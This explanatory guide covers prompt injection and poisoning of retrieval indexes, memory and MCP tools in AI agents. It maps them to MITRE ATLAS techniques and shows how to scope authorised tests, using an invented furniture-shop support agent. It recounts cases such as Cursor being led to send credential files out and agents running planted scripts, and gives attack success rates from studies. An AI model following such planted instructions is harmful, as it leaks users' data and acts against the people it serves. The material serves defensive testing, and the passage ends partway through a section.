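# Retrieval and tool connections as attack paths into AI systems, and how to scope tests of them

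## How agents read documents and call tools, and what staging and access mean

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps towards a task using the tools connected to it. A company might use one to answer questions using its internal wiki, sort incoming mail or change code. These tasks need text that the model did not learn in training, so the surrounding software fetches documents, search results and messages and places them in the context, which is all the text the model reads at one time. People other than the agent's user wrote much of that text, and outsiders built many of the tools.

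Retrieval and tool connections both give an attacker a way in. Someone who can edit a wiki page, send an email or publish a tool may be able to influence the agent without stealing a password or exploiting a software bug. In an authorised test, the tester imitates this by planting a marker, which is a unique, harmless string or instruction, and tracking how far it travels. Planning or judging such a test requires some knowledge of how text reaches the model.

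### From a document to the context

A retrieval pipeline collects documents, indexes them, and inserts those that match a query into the model's context. Practitioners often call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Most designs follow these steps in the same order.

The pipeline starts by collecting documents from a list of places, such as a wiki, a shared drive, a mailbox or a set of websites. Often no one approves each document. Researchers at the security company Zenity found that Microsoft 365 Copilot indexed every email that arrived in an inbox, including those the recipient never opened. The case appears in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

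Next, the pipeline splits each document into chunks, typically a few hundred words long, because whole documents would take up too much of the context and make matching less precise. An embedding model, a smaller neural network, then turns each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) encodes descriptions of tool servers with an embedding model that produces 384 numbers per text; other models produce several thousand. The pipeline stores the vectors in the index, along with each chunk's text and usually some metadata such as source and date.

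All of this happens before anyone asks a question. When a query arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector *q*, and the pipeline looks for the stored vectors *d* that lie closest to it. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

A value near 1 means the vectors point almost the same way, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. The pipeline takes the *k* highest-scoring chunks, where *k* is often between 3 and 20, and pastes their text into the context beside the user's question. Large indexes use approximate search to save time, and many systems add keyword matching or a second model that re-sorts the results.

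The formula doesn't account for who wrote a chunk or whether it is true. Unless the builder adds a filter, a paragraph from a stranger's email is scored the same way as one from the staff handbook. If a tester's marker doesn't appear, the pipeline may not have collected documents since the tester planted it, the splitter may have put it in a different chunk from the words that match the query, or *k* other chunks may have scored higher. In each case the model never saw the marker, so the tester has learned nothing about how the model would have treated it. After a test, a copy of a deleted document can remain in the index until the pipeline next synchronises.

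### From a tool definition to an action

A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as one that searches mail or sends a message. The model only reads and produces text, and a surrounding program runs the tools.

That program first adds a definition of each available tool to the context, with a name, a plain-language description, and a list of parameters. When the user makes a request, the model picks a tool whose description fits and writes a call in a fixed format, including arguments such as a sender and a date range for a mail search. The program parses the call, checks it against any permissions the builder has set, perhaps asks the user to confirm, and runs the function. It then adds the result to the context as more text. The model may then answer the user or call another tool with arguments taken from the first result.

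Outside text can enter this loop through a tool's result, which may contain a web page or an email, or through the tool's definition. Every agent that loads a tool takes its description into context, so whoever writes the description can put text there. A poisoned tool exploits this. Retrieval and tool use also overlap, because many builders give the agent the index as a search tool. The model then chooses when to query the index, and the retrieved chunks arrive as a tool result.

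The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that gives AI applications and tools a common interface, which saves developers the work of connecting each application to each tool separately. Anthropic developed it and later contributed it to the Linux Foundation. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to AI applications. An MCP client is the component inside the AI application that holds the connection to a server. As Sohail describes, a server can offer tools, resources (data for the application to read) and prompts (reusable templates for an interaction). After a handshake, the client requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns their names, descriptions and parameter schemas. The application passes these to the model as context.

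An MCP server can run on the user's machine and exchange messages with the client over standard input and output, or it can run elsewhere and communicate over HTTP. The operator of a remote server can change what it returns without touching the user's machine, so the tool definitions a tester reviews may differ from the ones the agent reads later.

### One context for instructions and data

The model receives the builder's instructions, the user's request, the retrieved chunks and the tool results as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes each new token from the whole sequence. A programmer can send a conventional database a command and its values separately, so that the database never runs a value as a command, but a language model has no equivalent separation.

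Builders try to separate the parts of the context by marking them with delimiters or role labels, and model developers train their models to give the user's words more weight than those of a web page. However, the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the weighting is a learned tendency that may hold for one phrasing and fail for another. MITRE lists discovering a system's delimiters as its own technique, because an attacker who knows them can use them to confuse the model.

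Even with better labels, there would be another difficulty, because users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document. Someone who asks a coding agent to install a project according to its readme is asking it to follow text that a stranger wrote. An agent that ignored all instructions in documents could not do this, so the model must work out which instructions serve the user's request, and it can get that wrong.

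Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user of the application and types the instructions into it. Users did this in early attacks on GPT-3 to divert the model from its assigned task or make it reveal its hidden instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user places instructions in content that the model will read. This attacker needs no account on the application, and the agent acts with the permissions of an unsuspecting user.

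Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They argued that letting a model process untrusted text retrieved by an application is like running a stranger's code. To test this, they built a chat application on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, and gave it tools for web search, reading pages, email, an address book and a simple memory. The initial prompt described these tools. Every tool returned content the researchers had prepared, and the application could not reach any real system.

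The researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. They placed instructions in a local web page and had the assistant read it through the browser's sidebar. This is still a good model for a contained test, because it let them test a live product without publishing anything that other people's assistants might retrieve.

The planted instructions steered both systems. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain prohibited prompts, but it followed the same kind of prompt when it came from a page. In most cases the model kept following the planted instructions for the rest of the conversation. In one demonstration, the chat application saved an instruction to its memory and, after a reset, followed it again when the user asked it to read the memory. Results were weaker for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Injections that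 worked in small examples were much less effective inside larger programs.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks but did not measure an attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach a stated attacker goal), and the models they used are long out of date. The study is therefore good evidence that the path exists, but poor evidence of how often a current agent would follow planted text. The path still worked in a February 2026 demonstration recorded by MITRE, in which the security company HiddenLayer used instructions in a web page to make OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, run a script.

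Direct and indirect injection are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Greshake and colleagues include as indirect injection a user copying text from an attacker's website and pasting it into a chat. The attacker wrote the instruction, but it arrives in the user's message. A test plan that reports the two forms separately should state whether it classifies them by who wrote the instruction or by how it reached the system.

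### Staging and initial access in ATLAS

Security teams commonly describe an intrusion as a series of stages, each with its own aim. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, applies this approach to AI systems in ATLAS. In ATLAS, a tactic is an aim of the attacker, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Release 2026.07 contains 16 tactics.

Initial access is the first point at which an attacker influences the target system from inside, and the ATLAS tactic of that name covers the routes to it. One of its techniques is Drive-by Compromise (T0078), which includes the case of an agent that fetches a hostile web page on a user's behalf. Prompt injection (T0051) is listed under the tactic Execution, although MITRE also describes it as a possible route to initial access. Testers can treat planted content as gaining access when it enters the context, and execution as beginning when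 the model acts on it. A test should record the two events separately, because an agent may read a marker and ignore it.

Staging means putting content, tools or infrastructure in place before an attack takes effect. The terminology is confusing here, since ATLAS has three entries whose names or descriptions suggest preparation:

| Entry in ATLAS | Kind | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Development (TA0003) | Tactic | Creates, buys or steals the means for an operation, such as accounts, infrastructure and prompts |
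| Stage Capabilities (T0079) | Technique within Resource Development | Uploads or installs those means where the attack can use them, such as a web page that carries an injection |
| AI Attack Staging (TA0001) | Tactic | Uses knowledge of the target, and access to it, to tailor the attack, for example by training a substitute model or poisoning the target model |

Planting a document or web page falls under Stage Capabilities, a technique in MITRE's Resource Development tactic. Writing the text belongs to the same tactic, which has separate techniques for crafting prompts and for crafting content that a retrieval pipeline will pick up. The name of another tactic, AI Attack Staging, is misleading because its typical techniques concern the model itself. It comes thirteenth in MITRE's ordering of the tactics, ten places after Initial Access. A tester who files a planted page under it will send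 readers to the wrong part of the catalogue.

A case study from June 2025 shows the sequence for a single web page. Researchers at Backslash Security put an instruction aimed at Cursor, an AI code editor, on a web page they controlled, and started a server to receive stolen data. MITRE classes both the page and the server as Stage Capabilities. Neither affected anyone until a user asked Cursor to read the page with a page-scraping tool, which the researchers had built as an MCP server. The tool returned the page's text into Cursor's context, which gave the attacker initial access. Execution followed when Cursor began to follow the instruction, which was to run a shell command that would send the user's credential files to the researchers' server. Cursor asked the user to confirm before it ran the command, so an attentive user could have prevented the theft.

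ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity grade based on the evidence for it. MITRE's release notes, *Updates* (2025), introduced and defined these grades in September of that year. A technique is Feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised simulated attack) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. It is Realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The Backslash case was an exercise, so on its own it could support a grade no higher than Demonstrated.

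The grades record the setting in which a technique has worked, not its frequency. One real incident can make a technique Realized even if it would fail against the agent under test. A tester can reasonably use the grades to decide what to try first. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter on the ATLAS website for roughly this purpose and reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. Because names and categories change, test reports that cite ATLAS techniques should also give the release number. For example, the September 2025 release renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation, and MITRE has since added a sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, for attackers who move from one system to another.

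## Mapping where outside text and tools enter an agent

To decide where to plant a marker, a tester needs a list of every place where text reaches the agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends tracing the path from untrusted context to a consequential action, then finding the independent boundary that limits the effect. The logs of a few ordinary sessions are a better starting point than architecture diagrams, which show only the connections the builders planned. The tester can go through all the text the model received in those sessions and find out who wrote each piece.

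### An example system

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent to answer its customers. Each new ticket (a customer's message and any replies) starts a session, in which the agent reads the ticket, looks up what it needs and sends an answer. The agent has these connections:

- an index, which the retrieval pipeline rebuilds every night from the shop's help articles and resolved tickets
- a ticket tool, which reads open and closed tickets live, including their attachments
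- a web tool, which fetches any address, mainly so that the agent can consult manufacturers' manuals
- an email tool, which sends messages from the shop's support address to any recipient
- a third-party MCP server for shipping, which looks up parcels and can change a delivery address
- a memory, where the agent saves short notes that the software loads at the start of every later session, whoever the customer is

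The agent signs in to the shop's systems with a single service account that can read every customer's tickets. No staff member approves its actions.

### Five questions for each source and tool

*Who can write to it?* Only staff can write help articles, but anyone with an email address can open a ticket. The pipeline indexes resolved tickets, so a stranger can get text into the index through a ticket. The shipping company writes its server's tool definitions and controls the results the server returns, but those results include delivery notes that senders and couriers typed. The answers show which attacker positions are realistic, meaning what a test may assume an attacker can write, publish or connect to at the start.

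*Who reviews it?* An editor approves each help article. Staff mark a ticket as resolved when the customer's problem has gone away, but this doesn't mean they have approved the text. The shop examined the shipping server when it connected it, but the operator can change the server afterwards. MITRE (2026) lists this kind of change as a separate technique, AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109). The map should therefore record the date of each review and whether anyone still maintains the tool.

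Outside text reaches the agent's context at different times. A resolved ticket can enter from the following day, if it matches a query. A new ticket enters immediately, and its arrival starts the agent. MITRE calls such events activation triggers (T0084.002) and notes that an attacker may look for them to start an agent from outside. Tool definitions load in every session, so the shipping company's text is in the context even when the agent answers a question about varnish.

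*Whose permissions does the agent use?* A customer can see only their own tickets, but the agent can see everyone's, so text that a customer writes may influence a program with far wider access. Giving the agent each customer's own permissions would limit what an attacker could reach by opening a ticket. It would do less about content planted in the index, because the agent would read that content while working with another customer's permissions.

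*What can it send out or change?* The email tool is the obvious exit. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that any tool that can make a web request can also send data out, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link. The web tool is therefore an exit as well as an entrance, because the agent can put data into the address it requests. The shipping server receives whatever the agent writes in its parameters, and MITRE grades theft through a tool's parameters (T0086) as Realized. The agent's ordinary answer is also an exit, because it goes to the person who opened the ticket, who may be the attacker. Limiting the email tool to that recipient would not close this path.

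### The map and its ATLAS grades

The table below gives the shop's answers, with the closest technique and MITRE's maturity grade for it in release 2026.07. It omits permissions and outgoing actions, which are the same for every row because the agent has one account and one set of tools, whatever it is reading.

| Path into the context | Who can write | Who reviews | When it takes effect | ATLAS technique | Grade |
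|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help articles in the index | Staff | An editor | When they match a query | RAG Poisoning (T0070) | Demonstrated |
| Resolved tickets in the index | Any customer | No one | From the next day, when they match a query | RAG Poisoning (T0070) | Demonstrated |
| Live tickets and attachments | Any customer | No one | On arrival | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) | Demonstrated |
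| Web pages | Anyone with a website | No one | When the agent fetches them | Drive-by Compromise (T0078) | Demonstrated |
| Delivery notes in shipping results | Senders and couriers | No one | When the agent looks up a parcel | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099) | Feasible |
| Shipping tool definitions | The server's operator | The shop, once | In every session | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions (T0110.000) | Demonstrated |
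| Shipping server's code | The server's operator | No one at the shop | At every call | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Implementation (T0110.001) | Realized |
| Results that the shipping server itself falsifies | The server's operator | No one | At every call | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response (T0110.002) | Feasible |
| Memory | The agent, after reading any of the above | No one | In every later session | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (T0080.000) | Demonstrated |

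The table includes the server's code, although the model never reads it, because a poisoned implementation can do harm even when the agent makes a normal call. A test that checks only for planted instructions would miss such an attack.

The shipping server has four rows because the remedies differ. If a courier's note contains a planted instruction and the server passes it on unchanged, the tool is working as intended and the problem is in the data. MITRE files that under T0099. If the operator makes the server return false results, MITRE treats the tool itself as poisoned. Changing supplier might solve the second problem, but not the first if the new supplier also passes on couriers' notes.

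MITRE grades AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110) as Realized overall, which matches the evidence for poisoned code, but its runtime-response form is only Feasible. Citing "T0110, Realized" for a test of falsified results would overstate the evidence. The categories also overlap, so the same path can have two grades, though it is equally open under either. A live ticket fits T0093 (Demonstrated) and can also fit T0099 (Feasible) because the agent reads it through a tool.

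### Ranking the paths

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect confidential data and send it to the attacker. One of his examples is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed their contents. Because a single connection can provide all three capabilities, the map has to list what each tool can do.

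Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs A, B and C, the agent should not work without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant. Its builder could remove A by letting it read email only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with nothing sensitive. The builder could also restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person checks the draft.

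The support agent has every element of both lists, so both give a clear result for its design. They are less help in deciding which path to test first, because almost every row of the table gets the same result. A tester can learn more by checking, for each path, whether the agent can read private data and take an outgoing action in the same session with that path's text in the context. Among the paths where it can, those that require the least from the attacker and reach the most sessions should be tested first. OpenAI's guide adds a useful measure of severity, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required.

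Live tickets seem the clear place to start testing the shop's agent. Anyone can write one, the agent reads it on arrival, and in the same session the agent can access other customers' tickets and the email tool. Resolved tickets come next. The attacker has to wait for the nightly rebuild and a matching query, but the text can then reach many other customers' sessions. Memory is third because an attacker can write to it only by influencing the agent through another path, although a note saved there will load in every later session.

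Web pages and delivery notes matter only when the agent reads them. The shipping server's definitions and code reach further, but the attacker would have to be the shipping company or break into it. Help articles rank last because the attacker would need a staff account. This order differs from MITRE's grades. Poisoned code is the only entry in the table graded Realized, but it ranks below tickets because far fewer attackers could plant it.

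### Where the trifecta and the Rule of Two rank badly

The trifecta covers only data theft. If the shop removed the web tool and had staff approve every outgoing message, an attacker would find it much harder to get data out, and the agent would score well against the trifecta. But text in a ticket could still lead the agent to redirect someone's parcel. Destroying data through an agent's tools (T0101), which MITRE grades as Realized, also needs no outgoing message.

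Meta's rule covers such actions because C includes changing state, but it is weak where an agent has A and C without B, a pair that Meta's original diagram marked as safe. Willison added a passage to *New prompt injection papers* (2025) objecting that untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm even without private data. One of the rule's authors agreed and said that Meta had made the diagram clearer.

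Even if the support agent had no access to tickets or the index, a planted page might lead it to send fraudulent messages to strangers, as long as it could still fetch web pages and send email from the shop's address. Whether this agent has B depends on whether the mapper counts the shop's email account as a sensitive system, so the map should state which systems it counts as sensitive.

Memory causes a different error because the rule applies to one session at a time. The shop could split the agent's work between two sessions. The first reads web pages and saves notes, with no access to customer data. The second reads customer data and sends email, with no access to outside text. Each session appears to satisfy the rule, but the notes carry a stranger's words into the second. Memory should count as untrusted input if any session that wrote to it had read untrusted text.

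The same problem affects Meta's suggestion that an agent can safely change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access, then loses the ability to communicate when it begins using internal systems. This protects the internal data only if the agent also cannot save it where a later session could send it out.

Human approval can also make a path look safer than it is. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. OpenAI's guide discusses an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Approval can control whether the agent sends a reply, but it does not undo the agent's access to sensitive records or prevent disclosure through another permitted path. If the shop's staff approved emails but the agent could still use the web tool without approval, the tester should still rank web requests as an uncontrolled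 exit.

### What inventories miss

Most inventories start from a list of connected systems, so it is easy to leave out the agent's memory, which the agent writes during normal work and no outsider connects to. To map it, a tester needs to know which sessions can write a note, which can read it, whether customers share the same memory store, and how to delete an entry.

A trusted document can contain text that nobody approved. The shop's editor approves the body of a help article, but a customer may be able to comment underneath it, and the pipeline may index both. Attachments can also carry unapproved text. MITRE's description of T0093 includes instructions inside images, screenshots and invoices that software converts to text, and its entry on hidden prompts (T0068) adds document metadata and text too small or faint for a person to notice. The tester should therefore ask who can write to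 each field that reaches the model, and compare what a reviewer sees with what the pipeline extracts.

Coding agents can change which tools and outside text they have access to while they work. OpenAI's guide describes a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug in a private repository, where some of the content tells the agent to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test. If the agent complies, it may gain code or tools that were not in the inventory when the session began. MITRE warns that changes to an agent's configuration files (T0081) can outlast the agent that made them and affect every other agent that shares the files. Comparing installed packages, connected servers and configuration before and after a session would reveal such changes.

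An agent may also delegate work to another agent that has its own tools. Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. A poisoned integration guide on the web got the model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a browser subagent. An inventory of only the main agent's tools could have missed that route. Zenity (2026) lists interactions between agents, embedded browser automation and delegated service accounts among common blind spots, but it sells products for monitoring agents and gives no figures on how often companies overlook these areas.

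OpenAI advises recording what should trigger a fresh review. For the support agent, the triggers would include a new source for the index, a changed tool definition, wider permissions for the service account and any new way for the agent to send or save text.

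## Testing content planted in a search index or in memory

A customer who wants to put text into the furniture shop's index only has to open a ticket and wait for staff to resolve it. That text does harm only if four steps then succeed: the pipeline ingests it, the pipeline later retrieves it for a real customer's question, the model follows it, and the surrounding software permits the resulting action. A tester who checks only the final result will often see nothing happen and won't know which step failed.

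### The chain in numbers

Call the four events I (ingested), R (retrieved), F (followed) and A (action permitted). The probability that all four occur is

P(I) × P(R | I) × P(F | I, R) × P(A | I, R, F)

where the bar means "given". Each factor counts only the cases that got through the links before it.

Some invented numbers show how this works for the support agent. An attacker opens a ticket about loose table legs that also tells the agent to email order details to an outside address. Staff resolve 90% of such tickets, and the pipeline indexes those. It retrieves the planted chunk for 40% of later questions about table legs. The model follows the instruction in 25% of the sessions where the chunk is in its context, and the mail gateway lets half of the resulting emails out:

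0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.045

That is 4.5% per query. If 200 customers ask about table legs in a month, the shop would see about nine such emails on average. But each ticket is ingested only once, and every later query depends on whether that succeeded. One time in ten, the ticket never reaches the index and all 200 queries are safe. Otherwise, each query carries a 5% risk, so a formula for independent attempts doesn't fit the 4.5% figure.

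The rate at which a model follows a planted marker depends on which queries the tester counts. Suppose the marker is already in the index and the model follows it in 10 of 100 queries. If the pipeline retrieved the marker in only 40 of those queries, the model followed it in 25% of the queries where it was retrieved. Reporting 10% as the model's rate would make the model look much more resistant than it is, and the error would become visible only when an attacker got planted content retrieved more often.

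The product also helps in choosing a fix. Halving any factor halves the product, but an attacker can change some factors more easily than others. If the attacker raises retrieval from 40% to 100%, the product rises from 4.5% to 11.25%. If the shop instead restricts the mail gateway to let out 5% of such emails rather than half, the product falls from 4.5% to 0.45%, and the attacker could do little to raise that 5% by writing better tickets.

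For false information, the last factor is close to 1, because the agent needs no special permission to repeat it to a customer. For example, a planted ticket might give the wrong advice on which varnish is safe for a cot. With the same numbers for the other factors, the risk is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 9%.

### Getting into the index

MITRE splits the attacker's work on this path into several techniques, all graded Demonstrated. In Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (T0064), the attacker finds out which sources the pipeline reads. Public documentation or the agent's own answers may name them. If the support agent tells a customer that its advice comes from an earlier ticket, any customer can learn that the shop indexes tickets. A tester can check for this by asking ordinary questions from a customer account and noting which sources the answers reveal.

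Retrieval Content Crafting (T0066) means writing text so that users' queries will retrieve it. MITRE notes that such text can carry a prompt injection or stand alone as misleading content. RAG Poisoning (T0070) means getting the text into the data that the pipeline indexes. For the shop, writing the ticket is T0066, and placing it where the nightly rebuild will collect it is T0070.

To test ingestion, the tester opens a ticket from a test customer account and puts a different random string in each field that might reach the index: the subject line, the message, a reply and an attachment. The tester should also put a control string in a help article. Staff resolve the ticket as usual. After the nightly rebuild, the tester searches the stored chunks for each string, directly in the index, because an agent that doesn't mention a string may not have retrieved it. If the control appears and the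 ticket's strings do not, something keeps tickets out, and the tester can look for the rule responsible. If neither appears, the rebuild probably failed and the tester should repeat the test.

If a marker stops at this link, the result should reassure the shop only about the field and route tested. The pipeline might drop an attachment submitted through the ticket form but index the same attachment when it arrives by email.

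False RAG Entry Injection (T0071) makes the clean-up harder. The attacker writes part of a document so that the model will mistake it for a separate search result, perhaps with its own title, author and date. The index has a record only for the real ticket, but when the pipeline retrieves that ticket, the model may treat the text inside it as a second document from a different source. Staff who search the index for that second document won't find a record to delete. They have to trace the text to the ticket that contains it, edit or remove the ticket at its source, and rebuild the index. MITRE adds that a false entry inside a regular one bypasses data monitoring tools.

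A tester can look for this weakness without reproducing the attack by comparing the sources the agent cites with the records the pipeline returned. If a cited document has no matching record, either the model made it up or it came from text inside another document. After a real incident, staff can use the same check to find which record to remove.

### Being retrieved for a real question

Many studies of indirect prompt injection skip retrieval by putting the planted text straight into the context, or by having the user ask about "the latest email" when the latest email is the poisoned one. Chang, Bao and colleagues measured the retrieval step in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026). They took 11 public document collections used to evaluate search, which covered subjects from finance to biomedicine and ranged from tens of thousands of documents to 8.8 million. For each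 collection, they sampled 100 queries, planted one malicious text per query, and counted how often those texts reached the top five results.

When Chang and colleagues planted text without adapting it to the query, it never reached the top five results in any of the 11 collections. After they optimised it for retrieval, using only ordinary access to the embedding model, it reached the top five almost every time in seven of them. The success rate was somewhat lower in the two hardest collections, but it typically passed 80% with more optimisation. They repeated the attack on a collection of financial questions against eight embedding models, both open and commercial, and succeeded between 90% and 100% of the time on each. On the commercial models, the attack cost $0.21 to $0.76 per target query.

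A tester needs to take care when applying either result to the shop. The zero result came from an all-purpose instruction unrelated to the question, and a ticket about table legs would start much closer to the query. The near-perfect rates apply to an attacker who knows roughly what the victim will ask and which embedding model the pipeline uses. When Chang and colleagues optimised text for one embedding model and tried it on another, the rate varied from high to as low as zero.

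A tester therefore needs a lower and an upper estimate of P(R | I), and neither requires a retrieval attack. For the lower estimate, the tester writes a normal ticket on a common subject, includes a marker, runs a sample of real customer questions through the agent, and checks the retrieval log for how often the marker's chunk entered the context. For the upper estimate, the tester assumes that a capable attacker will always succeed and sets P(R | I) to 1. With the invented numbers, the shop would report a risk between 4.5% and 11.25%. A single figure based on an ordinary ticket would not show how much a capable attacker could raise the risk.

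The log should record the query the agent sent to the index. Chang and colleagues saw agents rewrite their users' questions before searching, sometimes beyond recognition. In one of their email tasks, the rewriting helped reduce the rate to 56% when they used a simpler method of getting text retrieved. A tester who queries the index with the customer's original words may get different chunks from those the agent reads.

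#### Why some subjects are easier to poison

The size of the collection made no visible difference in these experiments, but how closely the legitimate documents matched the query did. Chang and colleagues measured this as the similarity between the query and the fifth-ranked legitimate document. Planted text has to exceed that similarity to enter the top five. In a medical collection where the similarity averaged about 0.64, the optimised attack never failed. In a large collection of web passages, the similarity averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 where it failed.

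The shop can calculate the same score from its own index. For each common question, the tester notes the similarity of the *k*-th result before planting anything. When that score is low, a stranger's ticket needs less similarity to the question to be retrieved. Questions about a discontinued bed that only one help article mentions, for example, might score lower than questions about varnish, which has 40 articles. The low-scoring subjects are the ones to test first, and better articles on them would help customers as well. Scores from different embedding models aren't comparable, so the shop should compare its scores with one another and not with the figures above.

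#### Chunking, reranking and keyword search

Chang and colleagues did not test their attack against hybrid search, which combines keyword matching with vector search, or against reranking by a second model. Other groups have tested both, with mixed results.

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how splitting a document into chunks affects planted text. They divided the best chunk's similarity to the query by the whole document's similarity to it. A ratio near 1 means that splitting barely reduced the similarity. At their smallest chunk size, the median ratio for three earlier attacks was between 0.30 and 0.34. All of the documents from those attacks fell below 0.70, the level at which rerankers reliably kept a chunk. Nie and colleagues then designed an attack to withstand chunking and reranking, and its median was 0.81. Small chunks therefore defeated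 attacks designed for whole documents but gave much less protection against an attack designed with chunking in mind.

Hybrid search, which combines keyword and vector search, has worked better against some attacks than others. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a simple version blocked every attack of one type, in which the attacker used the embedding model's internals to tune a pair of documents. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports a smaller effect against a different attack, whose planted passages reached the top ten results for 84.6% of queries with no defence, 73.2% with reranking, and 67.3% with hybrid search and reranking together. With both defences in place, the attack still succeeded 41.5% of the time. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) tested how much an attacker needs to know about a query. Under hybrid search, an attacker who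 knew two randomly selected terms from each query in a set of long scientific queries could get planted text retrieved for 39.5% of them. That figure doesn't show whether a model would have acted on the text.

For the support agent, these results mean the tester should run the whole pipeline with its real chunk size, keyword search and reranker. An attack success rate from a paper that used vector search alone could be much too high for the shop, or too low if the paper's attack was poorly suited to the shop's settings. If a marker fails to get through the complete pipeline, that shows the settings keep out ordinary text, but text written to get past them might still get through.

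### Being followed by the model

Early research on poisoned indexes was about false answers, not instructions. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) presented what it called the first attack of this kind. The attacker chose a question and a wrong answer, then added five texts to a database of millions. The system gave the attacker's answer 90% of the time. This result depended heavily on the setting, though people still quote it as evidence that a handful of documents can control a very large index.

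*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. If an attacker plants five texts and the system retrieves five, the planted texts could fill all five places. The model would then see none of the other documents in the database, however many there were.

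Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how much such results depend on a shortage of correct documents. They ran 13 attacks on five standard question-answering datasets, then on a medium and a large expansion of each, which added texts containing the right answers. The pipeline retrieved five texts per question, and GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, wrote the answers. The table gives the success rates of three attacks on two datasets. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* proposed one of them, CorruptRAG, and its figures are for the stronger of its two variants on the expanded data.

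| Attack | Dataset | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG | MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| Planted instruction | Natural Questions | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| Planted instruction | MS MARCO | 90% | 33% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG | Natural Questions | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG | MS MARCO | 96% | 66% | 44% |

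In the original Natural Questions dataset, most queries retrieved only one text with the correct answer, which left four places open for planted texts. The expanded versions filled those places with correct texts. As a result, fewer planted texts reached the context, and those that did had less effect because the model saw more evidence against them. CorruptRAG held up best because each of its texts had more influence on the model.

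The shop should therefore be wary of carrying over either column, because its index may have a dozen articles on varnish, like the expanded datasets, and a single old ticket about a discontinued bed, like the original ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that PoisonedRAG did worse in their setting than first reported. They put this down to a change of model, since the original was no longer available, so an attack success rate can go out of date when the model it was measured on is no longer available.

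To test whether the agent accepts false information, the tester can plant a harmless invented fact, such as a made-up name for a screw, and ask about it in a new session. If the index also contains the correct name, the result shows how the model handles a conflict. To test whether the agent follows planted instructions, the text should ask for something harmless that the agent could not produce by quoting it, such as the sum of two given numbers at the end of its answer. The total in the answer shows that the agent followed the instruction, while the two numbers show only that it repeated the text.

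If retrieval is too rare to give the tester enough cases, the tester can put the marker's chunk directly into the context, in its usual place among the other results. Chang and colleagues found that skipping retrieval can be misleading even about how the model responds to an instruction. They tested agents on a collection of real company emails, using ten common questions, one planted email per question and five runs. GPT-4o-mini carried out an order to run a harmful script in 4% of cases when they assumed that the agent would always see the instruction, and in 26% when the agent had to retrieve a version optimised for the question. These percentages are rough because there were only ten questions. The added text changed how the model treated the instruction as well as whether it was retrieved, so P(F | I, R) depends on both the model and the particular text.

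If a model ignores the marker, that shows it ignored this wording in this context, but it is weak evidence of how the next model will behave or how this one would treat a more persuasive text. Zhang and colleagues compared ten models and found that the planted instruction succeeded about 90% of the time against most of them and 65% of the time against Claude. All of those models are now old, and the shop should repeat this part of the test whenever it changes the model it uses.

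### Getting the action permitted

When the agent retrieves a planted ticket to answer a customer's question, its answer goes to the customer, not to the attacker who wrote the ticket. To steal data, the attacker must therefore get the agent to send it out through another channel, such as the email tool or the web tool.

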